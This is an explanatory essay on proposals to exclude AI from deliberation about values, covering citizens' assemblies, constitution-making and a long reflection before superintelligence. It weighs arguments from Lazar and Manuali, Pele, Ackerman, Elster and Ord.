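# AI-free deliberation and the cost of excluding AI from reflection on values

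## What it means to keep AI out of reflection on values

AI-free deliberation is discussion about values from which people deliberately exclude artificial intelligence. So far it is mostly a proposal. Its supporters would apply it to conventions that write constitutions and to citizens' assemblies, in which a group of people chosen by lottery learn about a public question, discuss it and make recommendations. Some would extend it to a long period of reflection before anyone builds superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Opponents answer that people have too little information and self-knowledge when they reason about values, and that AI could help with both. Few proposals explicitly call for excluding AI entirely. Much of the case for exclusion rests on the work of people who worry about some particular use of AI but stop well short of proposing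 a ban.

### Value reflection and the route it takes

Value reflection is thinking, alone or with others, about what a person ought to want or what a society should aim for, as distinct from how to get it. A couple are reflecting on their values when they ask whether owning a house matters to them, but not when they compare mortgage rates.

Public questions usually mix the two kinds of thinking. If 100 people met over four weekends to decide whether AI systems should have legal rights, they would need to know what current systems can do and how the law already treats companies, which hold some legal rights without being human. Those are questions of fact. Whether a being must be able to suffer before the law owes it anything is a question of value, and a better briefing would not settle it. *What an AI citizens’ assembly should and should not decide* argues that assemblies are unusually well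 suited to stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear for it. Its example is the French Citizens' Convention for Climate, whose members turned a long-term emissions target into policy proposals while also deliberating about social justice and acceptable burdens.

How people reach an answer matters more for questions of value than for questions of fact. Engineers can discover that a bridge design is bad when the bridge sags, but reflection on values has no such test. On one common philosophical view, what a person ought to value is what they would value after reflecting well, so the process makes the answer right, and a different process may make a different answer right. Someone who believes moral truths hold regardless of what anyone thinks can reject that view, but still has no instrument for detecting those truths and correcting reflection that has gone wrong.

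Suppose the invented assembly hears on its first morning from a man who describes years of daily conversation with a companion chatbot, and only on the third weekend from an engineer who explains how developers train such a system to sound attached. If the two speakers swapped places, the same 100 people might recommend something else, even though they would have heard the same testimony by the end. It would be hard to say which order was correct.

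Experiments suggest that the first people to speak can have this much influence, at least where others have not yet formed a view. *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization* (Macy, Deri and colleagues, 2019) reports two online experiments with 4,581 Democrats and Republicans in the United States. Each experiment randomly sorted participants into ten separate "worlds" and asked for their opinions on up to 20 unfamiliar issues. In eight of the worlds, participants could see which party's members had so far been more likely to agree with a statement. In the other two they could not, and in the first experiment the parties in those two worlds did not differ significantly on any issue. The parties did split in the eight worlds with social influence, but the direction of the split varied. On 13 of the 20 statements, Democrats were more likely to agree in some worlds and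 Republicans in others. The later split correlated much more strongly with the views of the first ten people to answer (0.67) than with the split among people who answered without seeing anyone else's position (0.18).

An assembly differs from these experiments, in which participants exchanged no reasons and the researchers reminded them of their party at every question. Macy and colleagues also found that an issue's own appeal to one party could tilt the result if the appeal was strong enough. Days of evidence and argument might or might not weaken the influence of whoever speaks first. But legal rights for AI is close to the kind of issue the researchers looked for, new and without a settled party line, and a language model that writes the first briefing or the first draft would be the early mover.

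### Persuasion and manipulation

People in a deliberation are supposed to change one another's minds, so the usual worry is about the wrong kind of influence. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the kinds. Rational persuasion changes beliefs, preferences or behaviour by giving people relevant facts, sound reasons or other trustworthy evidence. Manipulation changes them by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's own decision-making. Deception, which plants a false belief, is a special case of manipulation. The paper uses "persuasion" for all of these, while other writers reserve the word for the rational kind, which makes the contrast with manipulation easier to state.

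The line between reasoned persuasion and manipulation is clear in theory, but El-Sayed and colleagues concede that it is hard to sustain in practice. In their example, a fitness coach may cite proven health benefits and also shame the client's body. Reasoned persuasion doesn't guarantee a good result either. Someone convinced by sound arguments to cook a child a nutritious meal may still do harm if nobody has mentioned the child's allergy. Similarly, a briefing paper on AI rights could contain nothing false and still mislead by what it leaves out.

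Exclusion is attractive in large part because of this difficulty. If organisers could reliably tell the two kinds of influence apart, they could admit AI and forbid only manipulation. Since they often cannot, a simple rule against AI looks safer, though it also excludes the good reasons AI might offer. El-Sayed and colleagues look for technical remedies, such as classifiers that detect manipulative text, and do not conclude that a ban is safer.

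### How a citizens' assembly works

Assemblies follow a fairly standard course, set out in a guide by DemocracyNext (DemNext), an organisation that promotes them. According to DemNext's *Before the Assembly*, organisers first send invitations to often 10,000 to 30,000 people, picked entirely at random. From those who accept, they select a group that matches the wider population on demographic traits and sometimes on attitudes. Local assemblies typically have 25 to 40 members, and national ones in Ireland and France have had between 100 and 185. The recommended minimum is four full days in person. Many national assemblies have run for 15 to 25 days, so the invented assembly's eight days would be short for a national question.

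The next stage is learning, for which a group of experts with differing views assembles an information kit that members read before they meet. Members then hear and question speakers, and can ask for others if they see a gap. In the discussion stage, trained facilitators move them between small groups and sessions of the whole assembly. Members draft recommendations over several rounds, with small groups developing the text and everyone then reviewing it. DemNext's *During the Assembly* says that members usually write the final text in their own words and should always have the last say over it. Finally, they vote on each recommendation, which needs 75 to 80 percent support to enter the report.

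Assemblies already keep some influences out. The guide recommends holding small-group discussions in private, so that interest groups cannot bribe or lobby members, and briefing members on what to do when a journalist or lobbyist approaches. These rules target people who want a particular result. They are harder to apply to AI, because the same chatbot can give a member both reference information and slanted arguments, perhaps in a single answer.

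The debate also involves two settings much larger than an assembly. One is a constitutional moment, a short period in which a political community remakes its basic rules. In *We the People*, the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman argues that a movement has the authority to make such changes only if it persuades an extraordinary number of citizens to take its proposal with unusual seriousness, gives opponents a fair chance to organise, and then wins a majority through repeated discussion.

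The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out its values before making irreversible choices. According to *What is existential security?*, the philosopher Toby Ord places this period after humanity reaches safety and before it achieves its potential. Estimates of its length in the reference entry *Long reflection* range from centuries to millions of years.

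### Where AI enters

AI can enter a deliberation in at least five ways, most visibly as a speaker. The University of Bath's *How AI could help citizens’ assemblies make well-informed decisions* considers several uses of AI, including one in which members might question a language model instead of a human expert. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) describes replacing testimony from real stakeholders with testimony from simulated ones. In the invented assembly, an AI system could also appear as an interested party. A rule against AI speakers would then exclude the only candidates for the rights under discussion, and whether that is a loss depends on how much one values their testimony.

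AI can also facilitate a discussion by managing turns, summarising what was said, or serving as an AI mediator, a language model that drafts or revises statements meant to express what a group can agree on. Chwalisz and colleagues draw attention to AI summaries that organisers hand back to members as "what you said". Such summaries can obscure or omit concerns raised by a small share of participants. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) gives an example in which 200 of 10,000 comments on a transit plan concern one immigrant neighbourhood, and an automated summary folds them into a general category or drops them.

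Participants can also consult AI on their own phones, without the organisers' approval or knowledge. A member can ask a chatbot about a speaker's claim during the coffee break, or rehearse arguments with it in the weeks between weekend meetings. Weinberg warns that information tailored to each participant can leave people in one discussion working from different sets of facts. That warning concerns tools that organisers supply, but private chatbot use could have the same effect, and others would be less likely to notice.

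Briefing papers are a fourth way AI can enter deliberation. The Bath research tested ChatGPT as a source of briefing material on assisted dying. Less conspicuously, an expert may deliver a talk in person that a model largely wrote.

The last path begins long before the first session. People arrive with opinions drawn from news, search results and conversation, much of which AI now influences. They also bring habits, such as asking a chatbot what the arguments are before trying to think of any. Weinberg, who favours AI in public deliberation provided that public institutions become able to govern it, writes that AI is already changing how citizens learn, assemble and deliberate.

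### Five degrees of exclusion

An AI-free space is a setting for deliberation from which people intentionally exclude AI input, to a stated degree. Stating the degree matters because AI input can arrive by several paths, some far easier to close than others. Five degrees cover the range, and each includes the ones before it.

1. No AI speaks or drafts in the room. Humans facilitate the discussion of legal rights, and members write every recommendation themselves. A member can still consult a chatbot over lunch.
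2. Participants do not use AI while the process lasts. For the invented assembly this covers the four weekends and also the weeks between them, when members are at home with their own phones and computers.
3. No AI goes into the materials or testimony. This binds the organisers and every outside expert, and someone has to decide whether an expert who merely searched the literature with a model has broken the rule.
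4. Participants live apart from AI-shaped media for the duration. The 100 members would give up news feeds and much of the internet, and would probably have to stay together between sessions, somewhat like a sequestered jury.
5. Participants come with views that AI has never shaped. No rule of conduct can bring this about. Organisers could only select for it, and a lottery that screens out everyone whom AI has influenced would no longer produce a cross-section of the public.

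Banning AI from the room would only modestly extend what assemblies do now. Isolating members from media would require them to change how they live, and the benefit would depend on how much the media would have swayed them. Even people whose views AI had never touched would still be influenced by other things, such as the order in which they heard speakers, which a human would have chosen.

The effect of each degree of exclusion also depends on the setting. During a constitutional moment, the whole public takes part in the argument, so a convention that bars AI from its own hall leaves most of the deliberation unchanged. A long reflection gives exclusion time to have effects that no assembly could arrange. Isolation from AI-shaped media is a hardship over four weekends, but a society that kept it up for generations would raise people whose views AI had shaped only through what they inherited.

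Which of these degrees is worth having, if any, depends on three things. The first is how strongly AI moves people's views, and how much of that movement is manipulation. The second is what people who deliberate together gain and lose from AI. The third is whether anyone can enforce an AI-free space at the degree they have chosen.

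## The case for excluding AI from citizens' assemblies and constitutional conventions

The closest thing to a general argument for excluding AI is *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, by the philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024), since published in *Minds and Machines*. They want to keep large language models, the systems behind chatbots, out of formal democratic decisions but not out of politics altogether.

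### Jobs a machine should not do even if it does them well

Lazar and Manuali examine several uses of language models that researchers have tried. A model can summarise what people have said. It can aggregate opinion, for instance by working out which of several summarised positions would satisfy the most people. The most ambitious use is to stand in for voters by predicting their choices on questions they haven't been asked. In the invented assembly on legal rights for AI, a model might condense three weekends of testimony into two pages and then draft a recommendation that most of the 100 members could accept. It might also use each member's answers to ten questions to fill in their vote on an eleventh.

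In their view, the record is mixed on whether any of this advances democratic values. Part of their objection is that some components of the democratic process matter apart from the results they produce, and that nobody should automate those. For example, many people would think the members had lost something if a prediction of the majority's preference replaced their vote, even if it were accurate, because they would no longer take part in the decision as equals.

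The objection that citizens ought to make a decision themselves doesn't weaken as models improve, because it applies even if a machine would have reached the same decision. By contrast, people who oppose AI summaries because they drop minority views should reconsider once the summaries stop dropping them.

The rest of the objection is practical. Lazar and Manuali note that in real democracies some people have far more power and money than others, and people disagree deeply about morality and politics. They argue that people therefore need fair and transparent procedures to reconcile competing interests and values, and that language models should not supplant those procedures. A member who loses by 78 votes to 22 can see why the recommendation passed and can ask for a recount. If a model instead writes a statement and the organisers adopt it because the model estimates that it will satisfy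 the most members, the same member has to trust the estimate. Better tools for inspecting models might ease that worry, but few losing members would be reassured if only specialists could check the estimate.

Lazar and Manuali therefore conclude that language models should stay "well clear" of formal democratic decision-making. They welcome them in the informal public sphere, the arena between a government and its people where citizens look for information, form publics around shared concerns and hold their leaders to account. This distinction is easy to defend, because everyone has to live with the result when a model takes over part of a binding decision. A citizen who gets a poor answer from a chatbot about a housing bill can ask elsewhere, and her mistake binds nobody else. In the later *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience* (2025), Lazar and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar similarly describe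 AI agents as possibly a cure for democratic weakness as well as a cause of it, but not something that democracies can depend on.

Citizens' assemblies are harder to classify than constitutional conventions. A convention is plainly a formal body, but most assemblies only advise. An assembly whose recommendations can lead to a referendum, as Ireland's have, is closer to a formal decision-making body than a city panel on cycle lanes is. Even for a formal body, the argument mainly supports the first degree of exclusion, under which no AI speaks or drafts in the room. Lazar and Manuali are happy for citizens to use AI to seek information, as a member does when asking a chatbot over lunch what "legal personality" means. Excluding AI from the room also would not stop it from shaping delegates' opinions before a convention meets.

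One reply is that the argument compares AI with full human participation, when the usual alternative is no participation. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026), in *Habermolt*, propose AI-delegated deliberation, in which AI agents deliberate with one another on behalf of human users. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* gives the example of a tenant committee deciding on a rent increase. Most tenants are not at the meeting, and the one who speaks for them cannot keep track of every nuance of their views or attend every important meeting. A tenant who would otherwise have had no voice loses nothing by having an AI representative.

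That reply has little force for 100 people who have given up four weekends to decide something themselves, but more for the millions the lottery did not pick. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* describes a "trilemma", the difficulty of achieving broad participation, political equality and real deliberation at once, and suggests that language models could ease it. If taking part is valuable in itself, an assembly gives that value to very few people, which should trouble defenders of exclusion. But AI representatives would not spread the value much further, since the tenant's agent would deliberate in the tenant's place. They might give the tenant better outcomes, which is a different benefit from taking part.

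Another reply is to accept the principle but dispute how much it covers. Few people think that taking minutes or translating a speech is valuable in itself, but summarising is a less clear case. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes Engaged California, a state programme first used to gather residents' views on rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires, and argues that only AI can sort contributions on such a complex subject at that scale. When there are tens of thousands of comments, an AI summary may be the only one anyone reads. In an assembly of 100 members in one building, people can write the summaries themselves, and choosing which of the day's arguments to carry into the next session is already part of deciding. The case for keeping AI away from summaries is therefore stronger in a small assembly than in a mass consultation.

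### Answering to fellow citizens

Members of an assembly recommend rules that other people will have to obey. On one familiar view in political philosophy, this gives them a duty to one another, which John Rawls called the duty of civility in *Political Liberalism*. On fundamental questions, citizens should be able to explain to one another how reasons that others could reasonably accept support their proposals. The duty makes sense only between people who can hold one another to it. Suppose a retired nurse in the assembly argues that an AI system must be able to suffer before the law protects it. The others can ask why, remind her of what she said last weekend, and blame her if she misled them. She will also live under whatever law results.

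A chatbot can make the same argument as an assembly member, and probably defend it more fluently. But no one can usefully reproach it, and it may support the opposite view in its next conversation. If it persuades the group of something false, nobody in the room is responsible. The case for exclusion therefore holds that the people who will bind one another must give the reasons themselves and be there to answer for them.

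The argument is strongest against an AI mediator. With Google DeepMind's experimental Habermas Machine, people write down their opinions and then judge statements that the machine composes. One language model generates candidate statements, and another predicts how strongly each person would agree with each of them. The participants' views may end up closer together, but they don't have to persuade one another. A commentary on the experiments in Communications of the ACM accepts AI as a support but objects to letting it replace the "messy and seemingly inefficient" relational work of democracy. It also raises the possibility that people assign less blame or praise to a machine than to a human mediator, and are less willing to endorse its statements even when the wording is identical. Surveys of public acceptance are relevant to that possibility, but they can't settle the objection to replacing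 relational work, because a group could be content with a mediator that lets its members avoid answering to each other.

How much this matters depends on the kind of disagreement. If a dispute over AI rights came from misunderstanding, a skilled mediator of any kind could clear it up and little would be lost. Noema's *Democracy Needs Friction To Function* draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that some human values are irreconcilable, as liberty and equality can be, so politics can manage the conflict but never resolve it. In such a conflict, somebody loses something valuable however the vote goes. It seems reasonable for them to want the winners to acknowledge that loss face to face, and a well-worded consensus statement can hide it.

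But assemblies routinely listen to people who are not answerable to their members. A foreign neuroscientist who testifies about suffering will not live under the resulting law. Lawyers speak for clients, and officials read out statements that someone else wrote. So answerability is at most a condition for deciding in an assembly, not for informing one. A member who takes an argument from a chatbot and puts it to the group is responsible for it, just as if she had found it in a newspaper, and the others can question her about it.

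The reply works only if she can defend it. A member who reads out a page written by a model, and cannot answer questions about it, has passed on a message from something that nobody can question. Older assemblies faced a similar problem with written speeches. Designers of constituent assemblies can forbid deputies to read from them, which favours people who can explain what they think. The co-citizen argument therefore justifies requiring members to speak for themselves, with no AI mediator between them, but it does not justify a ban on consulting AI.

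The invented assembly can exclude an AI system for not being a fellow citizen without prejudging the question of its rights. Companies have legal rights but no seats in citizens' assemblies. An assembly on asylum can hear from refugees who have no vote in it, and one on schools can hear from children. The argument rules out AI systems as members, at least for now, but leaves open whether to hear one as a witness.

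### Who controls the model

When organisers use a language model to brief members or group their comments, someone outside the assembly, usually a large technology company, has already chosen how that model behaves. The company decides what the model is trained on, which topics it treats with caution and how it frames contested questions, and it may update the model between sessions. The company can influence the assembly without intending to, because agenda power consists largely of small choices about what comes first and what counts as the same point, and the model makes hundreds of these choices.

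In the Habermas Machine experiments, for instance, the researchers had a language model generate the "potentially divisive" questions that groups would discuss, starting from a small set of examples. A model trained on past text will tend to generate questions that people have already argued about. It is less likely to generate questions about what everyone takes for granted, although overturning a settled assumption is sometimes the most important thing a deliberation can do. An assembly on slavery in 1700 would have needed to discuss whether slavery was acceptable, which few texts of the time treated as an open question.

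The European Union's citizens' panels offer examples of technology shaping a discussion. At a 2023 panel on virtual worlds, a virtual-reality artist appeared as her own avatar and presented the metaverse as a place where people could escape the injustices of the physical world. The organisers also gave members headsets to meet inside a simulated European Commission. The panel's final recommendations called for close cooperation with the private sector. At another panel that spring, on studying and training abroad, the organisers used the image generator DALL-E to make portraits of the kinds of people the policy was for. Several portraits showed women of colour, who were mostly missing from the panel. These examples do not prove that the technology changed the outcome, but the portraits let the organisers represent people they had not managed to invite.

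Critics of the assembly movement build a larger argument on such cases. In their view, using AI to improve assemblies addresses technical faults, such as small size or slow translation, but not the fault that matters: assemblies gather isolated individuals and bypass the parties, unions and social movements through which people without much power have usually obtained some. They add that a company supplying the tools gains a reputation for supporting democracy. Henry Farrell and Hahrie Han, in *AI and Democratic Publics*, likewise find the scholarly focus on deliberation and selection by lottery too narrow. In a companion post, *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, Farrell describes existing democracy as a struggle over power and resources, and notes that one OpenAI proposal would stay non-binding unless the company chose otherwise.

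These critics give a reason to distrust corporate AI in assemblies, but they do not ask for AI-free assemblies. A ban would leave most of their complaint unaddressed, because an assembly without computers would still bypass the unions, and the government that commissioned it would still have set the question. *The Algorithmic Hand* (2025) suggests that AI may change the basic economics of collective action, which would give these critics a reason to want it. If AI makes organising cheaper, a tenants' union with no staff might gain more from it than a ministry that already has hundreds.

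A more direct reply is to change who controls the model. NCDD's *What Carnegie California Says About AI's Role in Public Deliberation*, from an American network of dialogue practitioners, lists Weinberg's proposed requirements: certification standards, audits that participants can use, and open-source platforms under public governance. These measures would address the risk of a supplier quietly altering the system. They would do less about slants that many models share because they learned from similar text, and they depend on a public body with the skill to run the platform.

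### The influences that assemblies already accept

Defenders of AI can also point out that no assembly has ever been free of this kind of power. Organisers choose the experts, experts choose which facts to stress, and facilitators leave some points off the flip chart. Lobbyists cannot enter the small groups, but they can brief the experts. Defenders can argue that a language model at least has no career to advance, and that if members can cope with all these people, they can cope with a model too.

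In a presentation on AI in law-making, the constitutional lawyer Pier Francesco Bresciani also compares AI in parliaments to experts and administrative staff. People rarely see these advisers as a threat to democratic legitimacy, and constitutions sometimes oblige parliaments to consider expert opinion, even when the experts' own discussions are opaque. In his view, the parallel weakens for "enhancing AI", which performs tasks beyond human reach and can limit the possibility of substantive debate. *Constitutional Opportunities and Risks of AI in the law-making process* (Bresciani and Palmirani, 2024) also distinguishes AI that assists legislators from AI that enhances what they do. A model that finds every existing statute on company rights does a librarian's work faster. If a model forecasts the effects of fifty possible AI-rights laws by a method that no member can follow, members can accept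 or reject the forecast but can hardly debate how it was reached.

Assemblies also accept experts only under certain conditions, such as hearing from several who disagree, and AI models could meet some of these conditions. Organisers could offer three models from different developers, disclose the instructions given to each, and let members cross-examine them. Anyone who thinks these safeguards are enough should support regulating AI as assemblies regulate experts, rather than excluding it.

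Even then, different facilitators would have different biases, so one assembly's mistake is unlikely to be repeated in the next. If a thousand assemblies used the same few models, they would all share the same slant. If one model had answered first in each of the separate "worlds" that Macy and colleagues set up, the splits might all have gone the same way, and anyone comparing the results would have taken the agreement as a sign that people had found the right answer. This seems a better reason for caution than any claim that AI is more biased than a person, but it supports keeping only some assemblies AI-free, as a comparison.

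### Sanctuaries

Another argument concerns what people need in order to think at all, rather than what AI might do to a decision. Antonio Pele, a legal scholar, proposed "AI-free sanctuaries" in The Conversation in 2023. He takes the idea from Shoshana Zuboff, who responded to digital surveillance by reviving the right of sanctuary, the protection that fugitives once found in churches and monasteries. Pele is concerned with mental as well as physical space, and argues that people who cannot switch AI off may lose the ability to acquire knowledge, have experiences in their own way and exercise moral judgement.

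His provisional manifesto has four articles. Anyone may opt out of AI support in sensitive areas, for as long as they choose. They must never lose money or social standing for opting out. Everyone has the right to have a human make the final decision. Public authorities should work with civil society and companies to identify areas such as health and education, and groups such as children, that need protection from intrusive AI.

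Pele uses "sanctuary" to mean stronger regulation, not prohibition, and says an opt-out may amount to "moderate interference" by AI instead of none. He does want outright bans in a few cases, including AI-powered search engines, which he considered unready in 2023. He doesn't discuss citizens' assemblies or constitutional conventions, so anyone who wants to protect them on his grounds would have to extend his argument.

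Pele's right does not extend easily to an assembly, because it belongs to individuals and people deliberate together. A patient can decline an AI diagnosis without affecting other patients. An assembly member who opts out of AI will still read a draft that her table wrote with a chatbot and hear arguments that others rehearsed with one. Her right means little unless the others give up AI too. Applied to an assembly, the sanctuary argument therefore leads to a rule for everyone, at the second degree of exclusion or beyond. That rule conflicts with the freedom to choose, on which Pele bases the argument.

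The rule would put some members at a disadvantage. A man who reads with difficulty may be able to follow the briefing only because a chatbot explains it to him privately and at his own pace, without the embarrassment of asking a facilitator in front of nine strangers. *Position: The Right to AI* (2025) starts from the opposite concern to Pele's. It builds on the human right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, and urges communities to demand a say in decisions about AI. On that view, a public body that forbids its citizens to use AI denies them a share in those benefits.

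The two rights may be easier to reconcile in an assembly than in ordinary life, because an assembly is short. Eight days without AI deprive nobody of scientific progress, and organisers can pay human helpers for members who need them. But the short duration also makes the benefit uncertain. If years of relying on chatbots have weakened people's independent judgement, eight days are unlikely to restore it, though an assembly may be one of the few places left where they practise it. DemocracyNext's *How can DelibTech strengthen citizens’ capacities to deliberate?* raises a related concern about civic skills. A longer sanctuary would do more good, but it would also deprive people of more of AI's benefits.

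### Constitution-making

The intuition in favour of excluding AI is probably strongest for constitutions. Albert and Frazier, legal scholars who have advised on constitution-making in several countries, write that AI can now draft a constitution for any country. They expect most people to answer "emphatically no" when asked whether it should, because a people exercises its sovereignty most fully when it gives itself a higher law. Yet there seems to be no published proposal to bar AI from constitution-making. Albert and Frazier argue that AI should help, because making a constitution involves a series of steps, some of which need less popular participation than others.

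Anyone who wanted a ban would have to build the case from older ideas, such as constituent power. This is the authority to create a constitution, which the French revolutionary Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, and later the German jurist Carl Schmitt, distinguished from the powers of the institutions that the constitution sets up. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) applies the distinction to its own simulated assemblies, in which language models play the delegates. The models have no sovereign political agency or democratic mandate, so they only approximate constituent power and do not carry out a real founding. This disqualifies AI as a founder, but it does not show that founders may not use AI, since conventions also use clerks, who have no constituent power either.

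Ackerman's account of constitutional moments comes closer to a reason for exclusion. He distinguishes these rare periods from everyday politics, in which elected officials decide while most citizens attend to their own lives. His examples from the United States are the founding, Reconstruction after the Civil War and the New Deal of the 1930s. He sets a demanding test for a movement in order to tell a people's considered judgement from a passing mood.

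People could use AI to fake the evidence that test relies on. Petitions, letters and crowded hearings have been signs of serious commitment partly because they take time. If one activist with a language model can write ten thousand distinct, heartfelt letters, those letters are no longer evidence that ten thousand people care. Barring AI from the convention hall would not prevent this. Ackerman's theory supports checking that real people stand behind what they send, but is neutral on whether they used AI to understand the proposal. If AI helped more people take the proposal seriously, the movement would have a stronger claim to authority.

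### What happens when a convention closes its doors

Conventions have shielded themselves from outside influence before, mainly by meeting in secret. Jon Elster's *Arguing and Bargaining in Two Constituent Assemblies* (2000) studies the effects of secrecy by comparing the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, which met behind closed doors, with the French constituent assembly of 1789 to 1791, which met in front of public galleries. Elster distinguishes arguing, in which delegates try to convince one another with reasons, from bargaining, in which they rely on threats and promises, as when a delegate from Delaware warned the large states in Philadelphia that the small ones might find a foreign ally.

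Publicity pushes delegates towards the language of argument. Damele's *Argumentation, negotiation and persuasion in constitution-making processes* summarises Elster's view that even purely self-interested actors may have to replace the language of self-interest with that of impartial argument. A landowner cannot publicly demand a lower tax on the grounds that he would like to be richer. He has to appeal to some principle, which may later bind him when it no longer suits him. But an audience also makes people perform, and makes it embarrassing to change one's mind. Madison said long afterwards that secrecy had left delegates in Philadelphia free to drop an opinion once they no longer believed it, and that the convention would never have agreed on a constitution if it had met in public.

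Pitseys, in *Why the Deliberative Ideal Justifies Publicity*, finds a similar mixture in a later case, the 2010 and 2011 negotiations over reforming the Belgian state. He grants that publicity can obscure information, encourage rhetoric aimed at the crowd, and replace open discussion with conformity or bargaining. He still concludes that the deliberative ideal justifies publicity.

Language models could weaken the useful effect of publicity. Having to argue from principle in public restrains the landowner only because good impartial reasons for a selfish demand are hard to find. A model can supply five in a few seconds and pick the one least likely to cause him trouble later. However, his opponents can use a model to find every speech in which he said the opposite. It is unclear which effect would prevail, but banning AI for both sides would at least make such reasons hard to find again.

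The Constitutional Convention in Philadelphia is a weaker precedent for shielded deliberation than it first seems, because it restricted what left the room but did little to restrict what came in. The delegates agreed to let nothing out without permission, and Madison's notes were not published until 1840. The document they produced has lasted more than two centuries. But Madison had spent months reading treatises and histories, and he arrived with a draft already written, the Virginia Plan. The Times Union's *The Trump Constitution* (2025) reports that historians regard this as his shrewdest manoeuvre. Secrecy kept the public from influencing the debate and left Madison free to set its starting point.

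Any delegate can now produce a polished draft without months of work and bring it on the first morning. Canopy Forum's *The Ethical Spirit of AI Constitutionalism* (2025) describes a scholar who opened a dialogue with ChatGPT about a new constitution for Louisiana in April 2024, when rumours were circulating of plans to rewrite the articles on the judiciary. If several delegates asked the same model, their drafts may resemble one another without any of them noticing why. Exclusion at the first degree would not prevent this. A convention worried about it would need to control what delegates bring, which the Philadelphia convention never attempted.

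Secrecy also harmed people outside the convention. Ferejohn, in *Secret Votes and Secret Talk*, accepts that bodies sometimes need closed sessions to work well but warns that such sessions can abuse the interests of outsiders. The delegates in Philadelphia agreed to count three-fifths of the enslaved population when allotting seats in Congress and to protect the slave trade until 1808, and enslaved people had no representatives in the room. The Constitution's endurance and ratification don't settle whether it was legitimate, and *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, a law review note, disputes that it was. Shielding protects deliberation among the people inside, so its value depends heavily on who they are. A citizens' assembly chosen by lottery is less open to this objection than a convention of 55 men picked by state legislatures.

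Iceland tried something close to the reverse after its banks collapsed in 2008. In 2010 a forum of about 950 people, most of them chosen at random, discussed the values that a new constitution should rest on. Voters then elected 25 people to draft it. The Supreme Court annulled the election over procedural flaws, so parliament appointed nearly all of the same people to a constitutional council. Over four months in 2011 the council published successive drafts online, streamed its open meetings and received about 3,600 comments from the public. All 25 members approved the final text. In an advisory referendum in October 2012, about two-thirds of those voting wanted it as the basis for a new constitution, but parliament let the bill lapse in the spring of 2013. Thorvaldur Gylfason, an economist who sat on the council, wrote the chapter "Chain of legitimacy" in Elster's collection *Constituent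 assemblies* (2018).

The council's unanimity suggests that a drafting body can stay open to outside influence and still reach agreement. It does not refute Madison, because the Icelanders had excluded a different group, sitting members of parliament, from standing for election. These politicians had the most to lose from a new constitution, and excluding them from the drafting postponed their influence, because they could still block the document afterwards. The American framers did roughly the opposite, drafting in private and then facing months of public argument in the states' ratifying conventions.

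Iceland's openness to public comment would be harder to repeat now. Its council received 3,600 comments, a remarkable number for a country of about 320,000 people, and members could assume that a person had written each one. Today a single user could generate that many in an afternoon. A future council might have to verify who is writing, limit what each person may send, or use AI to sort the comments, which would bring a model into the drafting process. A closed convention would avoid this problem but would have another reason to restrict chatbots. A delegate who pastes a draft article into a commercial service to improve the wording has sent it to an outside company, which would have broken the secrecy rule of the 1787 convention.

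## The case for a long period of human reflection before superintelligence

Supporters of a long reflection want people to work out their goals, even if that takes centuries, before making choices that nobody could undo. Building superintelligence may be one such choice. Settling other galaxies may be another, because the settlers would carry their values with them and later generations on Earth could not call them back. By contrast, Americans eventually undid the bargain over slavery that their founders had struck behind closed doors, though it took a civil war and three constitutional amendments.

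### Safety first

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord argues that humanity should reach existential security before it starts to reflect. Existential security is a state in which the risk of permanently losing humanity's potential is low and stays low. Extinction would destroy that potential, as would an unrecoverable collapse or an inescapable dystopia.

*What is existential security?* quotes the arithmetic for why the risk must stay low. If the risk stayed at 1 percent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average. If people cut the risk by a tenth each century, to 0.9 percent, then 0.81 percent and so on, they would have a better than 90 percent chance of never suffering such a catastrophe. A society that reflected for 10,000 years at a constant 1 percent per century would more likely than not suffer one before it finished.

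Safety has to come first because people cannot learn about these risks by trial and error. In an interview with Andy Fitch for the Los Angeles Review of Books blog, Ord says that this approach has served humanity well, but that after an existential catastrophe there would be no chance to apply the lesson. He objects that societies push their most talented people into developing new technology and put little effort into managing what follows, though he does not think new technology is bad on balance.

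Ord would not suspend ordinary life during the long reflection. *The Precipice* compares it to the Renaissance, which ran for centuries across many fields while most other activity carried on. People could act boldly before they finished reflecting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aims before each step that might be irreversible. In a note from the book, reproduced in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), Ord considers requiring a large supermajority for choices that would close off many others.

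William MacAskill, a philosopher who developed the idea alongside Ord, gives a version in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) that follows the same order as Ord's but relies more on experiment. Different societies would try different ways of living, and fairly free migration would provide evidence about which ones worked, since people presumably move to places where they expect to live better. He would discourage lying and brainwashing, especially by politicians. He would also prevent any one culture from becoming strong enough to conquer the rest, possibly through international limits on a country's population. Such a limit conflicts with free migration, because a popular country that reached it would have to turn people away, and migration would no longer show where people wanted to live.

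Both philosophers think humanity would lose little by waiting. MacAskill points out that humanity might survive for billions of years, so spending 10,000 years working out its purpose would be like a person taking a few minutes to choose a career. The AI researcher Paul Christiano has guessed that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the future's value. At that rate, 10,000 years would lose one part in 100,000, and a small improvement in the outcome would easily make up for that. But someone with a disease that superintelligence might have cured would lose everything by waiting, even though her loss would barely change a total that covers billions of years. A government would have to ask many people in her position to wait.

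### Which AI would have to wait

For several years it was unclear whether the long reflection was meant to come before or after superintelligence. In the 2018 interviews that MichaelA collected, MacAskill imagined people with far greater technological power than today and "vast intelligence" at their disposal. AI systems would do moral philosophy, offer arguments and perhaps create new moral experiences for people to learn from. People would still judge what was right, or hand that judgement over only gradually. He called it reckless to tell obedient machines to find out what is right and then do it.

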